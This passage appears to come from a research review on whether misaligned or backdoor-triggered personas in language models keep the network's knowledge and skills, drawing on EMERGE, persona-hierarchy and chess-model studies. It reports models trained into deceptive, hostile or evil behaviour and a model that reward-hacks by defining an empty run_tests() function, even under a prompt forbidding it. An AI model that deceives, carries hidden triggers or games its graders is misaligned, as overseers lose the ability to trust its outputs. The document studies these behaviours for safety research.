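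Hu and colleagues suggest that these prompts push the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. The prompts improve performance on tasks that reward format and tone but reduce it on tasks that need an exact answer. Consistent with this, a safety-monitoring persona raised models' refusal rate for harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. This change in propensity is large compared with the few points of accuracy that models lose with this kind of prompt.

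Faulty portrayal or distraction by the persona description could explain why an expert persona knows less than the Assistant, but full inheritance and suited ability could not. I favour distraction because longer descriptions do more damage. Results for two models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1 also support this view, since almost any persona improved their reasoning, coding and science answers, whether or not its expertise was relevant. Hu and colleagues attribute the improvement mostly to the extra text, which seems to set off longer chains of reasoning.

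*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) also concludes that expert roles mainly change the character of answers and don't broadly improve capability. The roles made answers seem more professional and better structured, but also harder to read and less direct. They helped most with advice in medicine and psychology, while plain prompts often did better on conceptual questions. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found no reliable benefit across 162 roles.

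If a triggered persona scores four or five points lower on a knowledge test, malice isn't necessarily the cause, since a harmless expert persona can lose as much. A one-word trigger such as "SUDO" adds very little text, so it should interfere less than a paragraph about an expert's career, but finding out how much less requires testing a benign persona with a similar trigger.

### Ability inferred from earlier text

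For the next group of characters, the network inferred how capable each should be from the quality of the preceding text, as no instruction specified it.

The clearest early example is again from chess. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million human games, with no other information about chess. Information about the players' skill helps with this prediction. A probe on the larger model's activations distinguished games by players rated below 1550 from games by players above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the same probe on an untrained network.

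Karvonen then let the model play against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program. From the normal starting position it scored 69.6%, counting draws as half a win. When each game began with 20 random moves, it scored 16.7%. The model may have matched its play to the random moves, as if very weak players had made them. The probe classed 99.4% of such games as low-skill, which supports this explanation.

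It is also possible that the strange positions were just hard to play. To separate the two explanations, Karvonen computed a skill vector from games by strong and weak players, in the same way as a persona vector. Adding it raised the score after random moves from 16.7% to 43.2%. That recovers

(43.2 − 16.7) / (69.6 − 16.7) ≈ 0.50,

or half of the loss, so at least that much was skill the model had and wasn't using. The other half could be due to unfamiliar positions or to an imperfect vector. From the normal starting position, adding the vector made little difference, but subtracting it cut the score to 11.9%.

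OpenAI's Codex, a version of GPT further trained on public code, provided a similar example even earlier. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that its programs were less often correct when the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger versions wrote more correct code overall, but that the gap in correctness between buggy and clean prompts also grew with size. The paper attributes this to imitation, because bugs in public code tend to come with more bugs, so a better predictor will produce more of them after a buggy beginning.

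Even if the bugs merely confused Codex, the gap could grow with model size, although we might expect larger models to handle the bugs better and the gap to shrink. If confusion always eliminated a third of the correct answers, a small model would drop from 30% to 20% and a larger one from 60% to 40%, so the gap would double without any imitation.

Evidence from later code models is harder to interpret. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models and found that GPT-4 completed 12.27% of bug-prone code correctly, compared with 29.85% of ordinary code. But bug-prone code is probably harder for everyone, and 44% of the models' bugs were identical to ones programmers had made before, which suggests that the models had memorised some of them.

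*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) checked whether models' training data contained the buggy version of a piece of code, the corrected version, or both. The models produced bugs more often than fixes in every case, and most often when the data contained only the bug. Yet on one measure, which compared the probability of the least likely piece of each version, the fix consistently scored higher. As with Maia-2's beginners, the models' output was worse than some of the information they contained. But repeating a memorised bug isn't the same as writing in the character of a bad programmer.

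Under the persona account, a current assistant should be less prone to infer its own skill from the text it reads. Buggy code in a conversation usually comes from the user, so it is evidence about the user's ability and only weak evidence about the Assistant's. None of these code studies tests this prediction. Fine-tuning on bad code is different because the bugs appear in the Assistant's own answers.

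### The Assistant behind the part

I think malicious personas probably keep the network's ordinary factual knowledge, but the argument that they keep its abilities in general has a flaw. The argument is that many models struggle to play someone ignorant even when explicitly instructed to, and nobody has told a triggered villain to be ignorant.

When a user asks a model to play a ten-year-old, the Assistant may still be the one answering, by working out what a ten-year-old would say. Developers have trained the Assistant heavily to give correct answers, so knowledge that a ten-year-old wouldn't have could easily leak into the performance. A trigger may instead replace the Assistant with another character, who has no request to interpret and no habit of helpfulness to overcome. That character might actually lack knowledge that a prompted character would only pretend to lack.

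One of Zhang's experiments shows how hard it is to tell from the outside whether an Assistant is writing a character's lines. Zhang asked the open-weight models to write the character's line as the author of the scene, instead of telling them to be the character. They leaked by 76 and 81 points in the two main conditions, compared with 82 and 87 when they played the character. These results would make sense if an Assistant who can see the whole scene writes the line either way. They would also make sense without any Assistant, because novelists often translate foreign speech for the reader and the network may have picked up the habit from novels. Zhang favours the explanation from fiction.

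The chess models have no Assistant. Karvonen's model learned only from games, so its skill fell because the network matched it to the players, not because a helpful character was pretending to play badly. The same is true of Maia-2, although it was deliberately trained to imitate weak players. A network can therefore make a character less able without a helpful character playing the part, and these characters' skill fell much further than that of the simulated Norwegian pupils. The comparison is loose, since the chess networks are tiny and cover only one subject. But if it holds, a persona that has fully replaced the Assistant could fit its description more closely than a prompted one does. A triggered beginner would then be worse at chess than a prompted beginner, while a triggered criminal chemist would be no worse at chemistry.

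Prompting a character also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it can't show what fine-tuning does to a persona's abilities. Even between prompts, results often don't transfer. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how 57 persona attributes, such as risk tolerance, changed models' opinions and decisions. Using the pattern of effects in one model to predict those in another was barely more accurate than simply adjusting for how strongly the second model responds to personas in general. Rewording the prompt also made earlier measurements less reliable in all six pairs of models tested. The study didn't measure ability, but since its results didn't transfer reliably between wordings, testers should be careful about assuming that results from a prompted persona apply to a triggered one.

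A direct comparison would give the same model the same character through a prompt and through a trained trigger. Experimenters could prompt one copy to play a Victorian doctor and train another to become that doctor in response to an arbitrary code word, using examples that contain no medicine. They would then ask both doctors about antibiotics, which a Victorian couldn't know about, and anatomy, which he could. If the triggered doctor knew less about antibiotics than the prompted one but just as much about anatomy, the Assistant would be the likely source of the prompted doctor's modern knowledge. If both prescribed penicillin equally often, the Assistant would probably not be the source, and results from prompted characters would be a better guide to triggered ones. The quirky models come close to the triggered half of this design, since a name in the prompt switches them to a character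 who makes errors, but their developers defined that character by its mistakes and not by what such a person would know.

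## How capable models remain after narrow fine-tuning makes them misaligned

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning on bad examples could make a model worse at everything, whichever persona it is portraying. Researchers have checked for this by giving misaligned models ordinary ability tests. They mostly tested always-on models, which portray the misaligned persona without a trigger. When a model had a trigger, they left the trigger out of the test prompts.

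### Evil answers and wrong answers

Su and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B in two ways, both without a trigger. They trained one set of models on an openly evil assistant's answers to ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance. They trained the other set on incorrect advice that showed no particular character, from data that Wang and colleagues had created. They then tested both sets on MMLU, a four-choice test of academic knowledge, again without a trigger.

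After evil training, the models were strongly misaligned, but their accuracy in the sciences, the social sciences and the humanities stayed almost the same as the original models'. After training on incorrect advice, both models lost accuracy across subject areas, but their misalignment scores were close to zero. This suggests that emergent misalignment is not mainly a symptom of a damaged network, because the more damaged models were less misaligned.

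The training answers may explain why evil training reduced the model's capabilities so little. The writer of the evil answer about the sore ankle suggests poor circulation, inflammation or nerve trouble, all reasonable guesses, before gloating. That writer knows some medicine and wants the user to suffer. On the persona account, such answers are evidence for a skilled villain. Incorrect advice could easily come from someone who doesn't know any better, so it is evidence for an incompetent adviser, who would presumably also do badly on tests of other subjects, such as history.

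A more mundane explanation is also possible: training a network to produce false statements may damage what it knows. This would also fit the pattern in MMLU scores, because incorrect advice is full of false statements, whereas the evil answers may contain few. But overwriting facts about cars should do little harm to a model's knowledge of the humanities. Losses across many subjects therefore somewhat favour the incompetent-adviser explanation, although a general habit of choosing wrong answers would also produce them.

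Giving the incorrect-advice model the history questions again, with instructions to answer as a leading historian, could help separate the explanations. Its score might recover if it had been playing an incompetent character, but would stay low if fine-tuning had damaged the network. The "hallucinating" character that Su and colleagues trained would be another useful case because its answers contain many falsehoods, such as blaming the sore ankle on an invented disease and recommending enchanted copper anklets. However, they report MMLU results only for the evil character.

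The near-zero change after evil training is also a little strange. The judge's definition of an evil answer includes using deception, so an evil character might be expected to give some wrong answers on purpose. Either that character answered honestly, or the Assistant was answering instead. MMLU answers are single letters, so they can't show which character wrote them. Su and colleagues already had a persona vector for evil, and measuring it during the MMLU questions would have helped settle this.

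The incorrect-advice result may also be specific to these two smaller models, which showed almost no malice. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same kind of data, it became malicious and broadly misaligned in every subject they tried, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance.

Wang and colleagues also compared training on obvious errors, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, with training on subtle ones that included more technical detail. The subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment on average. The persona account predicts this, because a technically plausible error suggests that its writer knows the right answer. However, models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd answers, which the grader counted as incoherent rather than misaligned, so the grading rules could have caused the difference.

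### Eight models and thirteen datasets

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* makes a broader comparison with its benchmark, EMERGE. The researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. None of the datasets uses a trigger, so all of these models were always-on.

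EMERGE measures eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery, deception and hostility to humans, using questions outside the subject of the training data. For each kind, the researchers calculate

shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A model that goes from 20% to 60% has used up half of its room to get worse, so its shift is 0.5. The overall misalignment shift is an average over the kinds of misbehaviour and the datasets.

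Capability is the average change in score on three tests that need no judge: ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions), GSM8K (maths word problems) and IFEval (following instructions that a program can verify). Coherence is how often a model's answers to the misbehaviour questions make sense, as a percentage.

| Model | Misalignment shift | Capability (points) | Coherence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
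| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

On average, models lost 1.36 points of capability after misaligned training, while the matched controls gained 0.14. Two models account for nearly all of the loss. The other six gained about 0.3 points on average, which is too small to be meaningful.

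Some of these six models are weak evidence of how misalignment affects capability. Qwen3.8-27B kept its abilities, but it never became misaligned. Its rate of misbehaviour only rose from 13.5% to 13.7% after fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that its unusual design may be responsible, because their fine-tuning method reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B are better evidence, because they became clearly misaligned and their capability stayed within two points of its starting level.

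The eight models produced these results without extended reasoning. Four have a reasoning mode, which the researchers turned off so that all the models would generate answers in the same way. A persona that can still solve a short word problem might do worse on one that takes pages of working.

### Whether lost ability passes for misalignment

Ministral-3-14B is the difficult case, because it lost the most capability and also became the most misaligned. For four of the eight kinds of misbehaviour (hallucination, flattery, deception and discrimination), the judge compares the answer with a reference, so a model that has forgotten a fact or misread the question can look misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* warns that part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability.

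The other four kinds, which cover abuse, hostility to humans, dangerous requests and requests about weapons of mass destruction, are harder to explain by lost ability. An answer to a dangerous request gets the worst score only if it contains usable detail, so a loss of ability should, if anything, make a model look safer. Ministral also went from almost no answers hostile to humans before fine-tuning to 46% afterwards. It's hard to see how getting worse at arithmetic would cause that. Lost ability may have inflated Ministral's score, but averaging only these four shifts still leaves Ministral the most misaligned model, at 0.48, followed by Llama-3.3-70B at about 0.26.

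Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much capability as Ministral, but its misalignment shift was less than half as large. Gemma-3-12B gained 1.3 points of capability while Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9, yet their misalignment shifts were so close that the researchers treat them as tied. The seven-point gap in capability seems to have made almost no difference to misalignment, though this isn't a controlled experiment because the models also differ in size.

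Across all 104 combinations of model and dataset, models that lost more capability tended to shift more on the four suspect measures, but the correlations were weak. The strongest, −0.27 for hallucination, corresponds to about 7% of the variation. On these four measures, the misaligned models shifted by 0.26 on average and the matched controls by −0.02, which also suggests that capability loss explains little of the shift.

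The controls, though, didn't lose capability on average, so they can't show how an aligned model would score after losing six or seven points. A better control for Ministral would be a model that did equally badly on the ability tests after harmless training, perhaps on clumsy answers from someone clearly trying to help. If that model also scored high on hallucination and discrimination, much of Ministral's shift on those measures would come from lost ability.

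Coherence fell in all eight models, but the drop didn't track capability. After misaligned training, Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points, yet it did slightly better on the ability tests. The scoring of ARC-Challenge may partly explain this, because it uses the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options and the model doesn't have to write anything. That explanation doesn't apply to GSM8K and IFEval, which both require written answers.

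Another possibility is that incoherence appears mainly when the misaligned persona does. The misbehaviour questions press models to deny facts or help with crimes, and conflict between the Assistant and the misaligned persona might well make the answers incoherent. A word problem about apples would cause no such conflict. If so, a model could keep its score on ordinary tests while its misaligned persona was much less competent than the model as a whole. The researchers, however, regard the fall in coherence as a side effect of fine-tuning, partly because Qwen3-8B had the largest fall but only moderate misalignment.

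### Which training data cost the most

The results for individual datasets allow a second look at the two explanations for the MMLU losses. These are changes in points, averaged over the eight models, for nine of the thirteen datasets:

| Training data | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong legal advice | −10.6 | −5.6 | −0.3 |
| Wrong financial advice | −4.1 | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Evil answers | −4.1 | −6.1 | +0.4 |
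| Wrong science | −1.9 | −3.7 | −3.6 |
| Wrong career advice | −0.5 | −3.1 | +0.4 |
| Wrong car advice | −0.2 | −3.6 | +1.8 |
| Insecure code | −0.4 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
| Made-up facts | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.8 |
| Wrong mathematics | −0.3 | −22.6 | +0.7 |

Differences of a point or two mean little, since GSM8K and IFEval used only 200 questions each. EMERGE excludes a test from its comparisons when the training data covered the same subject. It excludes ARC-Challenge for the science, evil and made-up-facts datasets, and GSM8K for the mathematics and made-up-facts datasets. The excluded scores are still useful here because they show how training on falsehoods about a subject affects knowledge of it.

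The simple version of the damage explanation, that false statements overwrite the facts they contradict, looks wrong. Training on wrong science lowered science scores by 1.9 points, while training on wrong legal advice lowered them by 10.6. Training on made-up facts had almost no effect on any of the tests, even though much of that data was about science and history.

The incompetent-adviser explanation isn't much better. It doesn't clearly explain why a bad lawyer would fail at science when a bad careers adviser doesn't, and it implies that someone who makes things up should be a poor student too. One or two fragile models could also account for much of the average loss across the eight, so it would help to know whether Ministral and Gemma-3-4B account for most of the losses after legal advice.

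Training on wrong mathematics lowered the score on GSM8K word problems by 22.6 points and barely changed scores elsewhere. The model may have lost some of its ability to calculate, or it may have learned to give wrong answers to maths problems. GSM8K can't distinguish the two because it only checks the final number. The second explanation is a reasonable guess, because the model that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained on wrong answers still gave the correct option a higher probability than the wrong one when it saw both.

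Su and colleagues found that training on evil data barely reduced capabilities and that training on incorrect advice reduced them more. The results in EMERGE don't fit this pattern, because the evil answers lowered scores by more than wrong advice about careers or cars, two of the three subjects that Su and colleagues used. The loss is noticeable but not enormous. On a four-choice test where the original model scored 90%, losing four points would leave a capability retention of about 0.94.

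Several differences between the studies might explain this. The evil answers in EMERGE came from a different dataset, which covers many more subjects. Su and colleagues trained on their data three times and EMERGE only once, so their incorrect advice had more chance to do harm. The tests also differ. GSM8K requires a worked solution, and EMERGE allows only 320 tokens (pieces of words) for it, so a model playing a villain might run out of room if it gloats before calculating. It might also give a wrong number on purpose. Neither gloating nor the token limit can explain the lower ARC-Challenge score, because the model writes nothing on that test.

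The safest reading is that training a model to be evil can leave its knowledge nearly intact, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, but doesn't always do so.

### Truthfulness is not the same as knowledge

Always-on models trained on insecure code scored 47.4% on TruthfulQA, but the conditionally misaligned models of Dubiński and colleagues showed no such loss when tested without the trigger. These were the fish-recipe model and another GPT-4o that they had trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations.

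Dubiński and colleagues say the fish result shows no general loss of capabilities. That seems fair for the model as people would normally use it. But EMERGE uses 200 questions from the same test, TruthfulQA, to measure hallucination, one of its eight kinds of misbehaviour. A fall in TruthfulQA scores would therefore count as lost ability in Dubiński and colleagues' study and as misalignment in EMERGE.

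The disagreement is understandable, because a model must both know the truth and be willing to tell it to answer correctly, and the 47.4% could reflect a lack of either.

Half of EMERGE's deception questions avoid this problem by giving the model the relevant fact and then pressing it to deny that fact. A wrong answer to these questions is unlikely to come from ignorance. Across all the deception questions, the average deception shift was 0.43 for misaligned models and −0.11 for the matched controls. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made models less willing to tell the truth, at least when the prompt encourages them to lie. This makes it more likely that unwillingness also explains part of the low TruthfulQA score.

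The deception results also have weaknesses. The original models already gave deceptive answers to between 40% and 70% of these questions, so the formula turns modest increases into large shifts. Gemma-4-31B started at 70% and rose by 12 points, which the formula converts to a shift of about 0.4. The two judges' agreement with the human annotator on deception was also low, at 0.44 and 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

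Supplying the facts could also help to measure ability. An ordinary four-choice test gives one score but leaves two unknowns, the share of answers that the persona knows (k) and the share of those that it falsifies (f). If the prompt supplies every answer, k is 1 and the persona's accuracy is simply 1 − f. Suppose it scores 75% when the prompt supplies the answers and 62% when it doesn't. Then f is 0.25 and, if the persona guesses whatever it doesn't know,

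0.62 = 0.75k + 0.25(1 − k),

which gives k = 0.74. A persona that scored 100% with the answers supplied and 62% without them would know only 49%. The second run of the test therefore tells the two apart.

This assumes that the persona lies equally often about facts from the prompt and facts from memory. But it might lie less often about facts from the prompt, because the user can see them and could catch the lie. The method would then underestimate how much the persona knows.

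### How the choice of models and answers affects the results

Experimenters often select misaligned models partly for being coherent, which could make misaligned personas look more capable than they typically are. In experiments that involved no trigger, Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with internal features, using the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. They found that within that limit, the toxic persona feature didn't make answers less factually correct. Stronger steering might have produced both more malice and more mistakes.

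They made a similar choice when they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving incorrect answers. Misalignment and incoherence both increased during training, so they used the latest version with less than 5% incoherent answers by a strict standard and less than 15% by a looser one. This makes sense for testing whether a model has become malicious, since nobody can judge motives from incoherent answers. It's less suitable for measuring how much ability a model loses when it becomes malicious, because the versions that lost the most ability are probably among those left out.

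Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on text written by people. The resulting models were broadly misaligned only if they were slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Damage to the model and misalignment may be more closely linked with human-written text than with synthetic data.

Critics have also questioned the misalignment scores. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites a 2026 position paper by Gupta and colleagues, who scored identical answers with different judges and cut-offs and got substantially different rates of misalignment. To check for this, the EMERGE researchers recalculated their results with fifteen combinations of cut-offs for coherence and misbehaviour. The order of the models hardly changed, and the size of the shift typically varied by 3% to 12%, except for Qwen3.8-27B, whose shift was almost zero. However, they fine-tuned each model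 only once on each dataset, so repeating the fine-tuning could give different results.

A more serious problem for measuring ability is that a model can be classed as misaligned while hardly ever portraying a misaligned persona. The insecure-code models in EMERGE lost only 0.4 to 2.6 points on the three ability tests, but on average they gave essentially no misaligned answers to the eight open questions that Betley and colleagues introduced. Fine-tuning did have some effect, since the models became more likely to stereotype people, with a discrimination shift of 0.18. Still, their mathematics scores are weak evidence of how well a malicious persona can do mathematics.

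Even a strongly misaligned model may return to the Assistant persona during a capability test. Anthropic found that coding help keeps models close to the Assistant end of its axis, and word problems might do the same. Capability results for a model that is misaligned without a trigger are therefore most convincing when the experimenter also checks which persona is present during the test.

### The shortage of tests with the trigger present

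None of these ability tests used a triggered model with its trigger present, although such a model makes it easier to control which persona takes the test. The EMERGE collection includes six datasets that require a trigger for evaluation, including the Hitler biography and insecure code with a backdoor, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* doesn't use any of them in its ranking of models.

Su and colleagues found that triggered models often answered harmful requests with usable content, so these personas had at least some practical knowledge.

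Results for always-on models may not apply to triggered ones, because the two kinds of training differ. Su and colleagues used 500 malicious examples for a triggered character and drew on 6,000 questions per subject for the always-on datasets. Fewer malicious examples should do less damage to the model's capabilities. However, the triggered models also learned from 500 good answers without the trigger, which train the network to keep the Assistant's abilities but not the other character's. Any loss could therefore be confined to triggered answers, and a test without the trigger would miss it.

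The TruthfulQA results are compatible with the mixed training having hidden the loss without preventing it. The always-on models scored badly, while the conditional ones scored as well as the original model when nothing activated the persona. If the fish-recipe model scored much lower when the prompt mentioned the sea, that would mean the loss was only hidden. If it scored the same, that would suggest the persona had kept more of the model's knowledge, although that persona appears so rarely that even a large loss might not show up in the average.

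The triggered models of Su and colleagues would probably be the easiest to test. Their triggers are short and strongly bring out the character, and MMLU has thousands of questions, enough to detect a drop of a point or two. Adding "SUDO" to the original model's questions would show whether the extra word itself lowers the score. Researchers could use the persona vector for evil to confirm that the character was present for each question.

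The backdoored insecure-code dataset suits this test because its trigger is just a short tag in front of the question. Other triggers would interfere with the results. The Hitler persona's formatting instruction could clash with the instructions in IFEval and lower the score for reasons unrelated to ability. Another trigger in the EMERGE collection is an instruction to continue a list of numbers and return nothing else. A model that followed it while solving a word problem could not show its working, and would probably do worse at mathematics whatever its persona.

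## Whether skills learned in post-training belong to the Assistant or to the network

Reinforcement learning made current models better at reasoning, coding and using tools, and the Assistant wrote nearly all the solutions during that training. The network could therefore have learned something closer to "the Assistant can fix this program" than to "this is how to fix the program". If so, a misaligned persona that fails at hard mathematics may never have had the skill.

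The most relevant experiments train a model under one prompt and test it under others. They mostly measure habits, such as flattery, so they are only indirect evidence about skills.

### The default persona and the local ones

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the default persona, which a model portrays when it has no special instructions, from local personas, which particular prompts call up. They hypothesise that the default persona also influences behaviour under the local ones. If so, training that changes the default persona should affect every persona, while the effects of training that changes only a local persona should stay in that persona's context.

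The study began with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, which was asked to answer harmful requests with only "ACCEPT" or "REFUSE". After fine-tuning without a system prompt, it accepted all of them. It still accepted 26.2% under a prompt that told it to refuse such requests. The original model accepted only 76.1% when told to be malicious and accept everything. In both cases, the model kept some of its default persona's habits despite contrary instructions.

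To measure how far a habit spreads, Zhao and colleagues defined narrowness:

Δ(s) = B(s; s) − average of B(o; s) over the other prompts o.

Here B(o; s) is how often a model trained under prompt s shows the behaviour under prompt o. The average leaves out any prompt that explicitly asks for the behaviour. For example, after training to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. The narrowness is 16.6 points, so most of the habit spread to other prompts.

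They also measured how far each prompt moves the model from its default persona. They ran 10,000 passages of web text through the model under each prompt, averaged the activations at the last position of the input, and compared the result with the average for the default prompt:

d(s) = average over the middle layers of [1 − cos(μ(s), μ(default))].

μ(s) is the average activation under prompt s at one layer. The cosine is 1 when two averages point in the same direction, so a prompt that leaves the persona unchanged has a distance of 0.

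Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned 120 models, one for each combination of two starting models, four behaviours and 15 prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's wrong answer, and writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. The prompts included a helpful assistant, an amnesiac and a string of nonsense. The correlation between distance, measured before the fine-tuning, and narrowness averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B (about half of the variation) and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation was stronger for some behaviours than others, and Zhao and colleagues use distance to predict which prompts will confine a habit more than others, but not how far a particular habit will spread.

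A correlation like this could arise just because strange prompts are easy to tell apart from the rest, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. They trained the model to answer web text under the prompt "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human" exactly as it would under the default prompt. The distance fell from 0.0221 to 0.0014. Training in bad habits under the mentor prompt then had much broader effects. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for agreeing with wrong answers and from 18.5 to −0.1 for cheating on tests.

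For comparison, they aligned two prompts unrelated to the mentor, which hardly changed the distance. Narrowness still shifted by 9 points for one habit and by 7.5 in the opposite direction for another, so changes of under about ten points mean little. The two large drops are well outside that range, but the drop for goblins, from 61.9 to 51.3, is borderline.

### Where a habit attaches

In a chat, the network reads a system prompt, which varies between contexts, then the user's message, and then a short, fixed marker that opens the Assistant's turn. Zhao and colleagues used patching to test whether a learned habit depends on the system prompt or the marker. They ran a fine-tuned model, replaced its activations at one layer with those of the model before fine-tuning, and checked whether the habit weakened. They did this separately for the positions before the user's message and for the marker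 after it.

The middle layers mattered most. Habits that stayed narrow depended more on the positions before the message, while habits that spread depended more on the marker. In a model that had learned to cheat on tests under the helpful-assistant prompt, patching the marker at only layer 16 cut cheating from 72% to 46%.

This gives some reason to expect a triggered persona to be capable. A triggered villain in a chat model also speaks after the marker that opens the Assistant's turn, so if skills attach to that marker as widespread habits do, the villain should have them too. The hypothesis also implies that the effects of most post-training should spread widely, because most of it takes place in contexts close to the default. But none of the four behaviours is a skill. Even for brief reasoning, the experimenters measured the length of the answers, not their correctness.

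The same work shows that a trigger can easily fail to confine a persona. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations with risky financial advice, each with a trigger in the system prompt. When the trigger was a meaningless number, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 57.1% of the time with the trigger and 48.8% without it, so the persona appeared almost as often without the trigger. When the trigger described the model as a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemists, the rates were 67.0% and 27.7%. A description of a character probably moves the model further from its default persona than a number does.

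They could confine the behaviour much better by adding a penalty to the training:

loss = error on the training examples + KL(original model ‖ new model), with both under the default prompt.

The second term, the KL divergence, is 0 when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ more. It protects the default persona while leaving the triggered one free to change. With this penalty, the misalignment rate without the trigger fell to between 2.1% and 4.6% for four kinds of trigger, and the rate with the trigger stayed about the same on average. Zhao and colleagues tested the models only for misalignment. The models would also be good subjects for an ability test, because the penalty should protect the Assistant's skills, which would make any loss in the triggered persona easier to detect.

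### A skill and a habit from the same training

One experiment by Zhao and colleagues does measure a skill. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming puzzles, under a prompt that addressed it as an expert Python programmer. They deliberately left a loophole in the grading. The grader called a function named run_tests(), which the model could define itself, and an empty definition earned the same reward as a correct solution. Using the loophole is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task.

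They then tested the model on new puzzles under the training prompt and three other prompts. The figures are percentages, and the margins are standard deviations across training runs.

| Prompt | Correct before | Correct after | Change | Reward hacking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert programmer (used in training) | 38.0 | 45.4 ± 6.3 | +7.4 | 49.8 ± 7.8 |
| No system prompt | 43.3 | 43.3 ± 2.4 | 0.0 | 41.8 ± 6.2 |
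| Helpful assistant | 37.3 | 43.3 ± 5.2 | +6.0 | 54.7 ± 7.2 |
| "Do not resort to reward hacking" | 39.3 | 44.0 ± 5.5 | +4.7 | 53.6 ± 8.7 |

The original model never hacked. After training, it hacked about half the time under every prompt, including the one that forbade hacking. Under that prompt, it failed to solve 56.0% of the puzzles and hacked 53.6%. Since only wrong solutions count as hacks, it hacked 96% of the puzzles it failed to solve.

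The skill transferred less clearly than the hacking. Accuracy under the three other prompts rose by an average of 3.6 points, about half the 7.4-point gain under the training prompt, while the hacking rate under those prompts almost exactly matched the rate under the training prompt. Even the gain under the training prompt is uncertain. The standard deviation across three runs was 6.3, which gives a standard error of about 3.6, so the gain is only about twice the standard error. The test also had only 150 puzzles, which adds more uncertainty.

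The accuracy figures could also mean that the training taught the model hardly any programming and only removed a handicap that three of the prompts imposed. Before training, the model did best with no system prompt. Afterwards, its scores in all four prompt conditions were within about two points of each other. If so, there was little new skill to transfer, and we should expect the zero in the second row.

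The grading loophole would also have weakened the incentive to learn, because a model that has found a trick that always earns full marks gains nothing by solving the puzzle. When Zhao and colleagues added a penalty similar to the one they used against backdoors, hacking fell to 0.2% or less. Accuracy rose by 6.2 points under the training prompt and by 1.8, 5.4 and 5.6 points under the others, so on average about 70% of the gain transferred. The margins of error are again wide, but this version is a fairer test of whether a skill transfers between prompts.

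None of the four prompts elicits a character very different from the Assistant. An expert programmer is much like a helpful assistant, so even perfect transfer between them would be weak evidence that skills also transfer to a malicious character.

### Skills learned under an inoculation prompt

Inoculation prompting seems like a natural source of evidence because the developer trains the model under one prompt and uses it under another, hoping the model will drop the bad habit but keep anything useful it learned.

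Zhao and colleagues included this method in their comparison. They trained the model with a prompt that described the loophole in the grading and gave passing as the only objective. After training, accuracy under the four ordinary prompts was between 37.8% and 40.0%, slightly higher than the original model's for two prompts and slightly lower for the other two. The model still hacked 23.3% to 45.1% of the time, with large differences between runs.

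The cheating partly carried over to other prompts, but no useful skill did. The model may have had no new skill to transfer, since a model told to cheat from the start of training has little reason to learn to solve puzzles. The result therefore doesn't establish that skills learned in an unusual role are hard to use outside it. Accuracy under the inoculation prompt would help settle this, but Zhao and colleagues' comparison covers only the other four prompts. A better test of skill transfer would be to reward correct solutions under a strange prompt, with no way to cheat, then remove the prompt and test again.

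### The goblins

A larger example of a habit spreading beyond its original context comes from a commercial model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of filling its metaphors with goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose. In 76.2% of the training datasets that OpenAI examined, that reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them.

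OpenAI applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. GPT-5.5, a later model that never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4.

Two rates can rise by the same proportion and still be far apart. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which works out to nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as without that personality. If skills behaved like this, a triggered persona would improve whenever the Assistant did but might remain far behind it.

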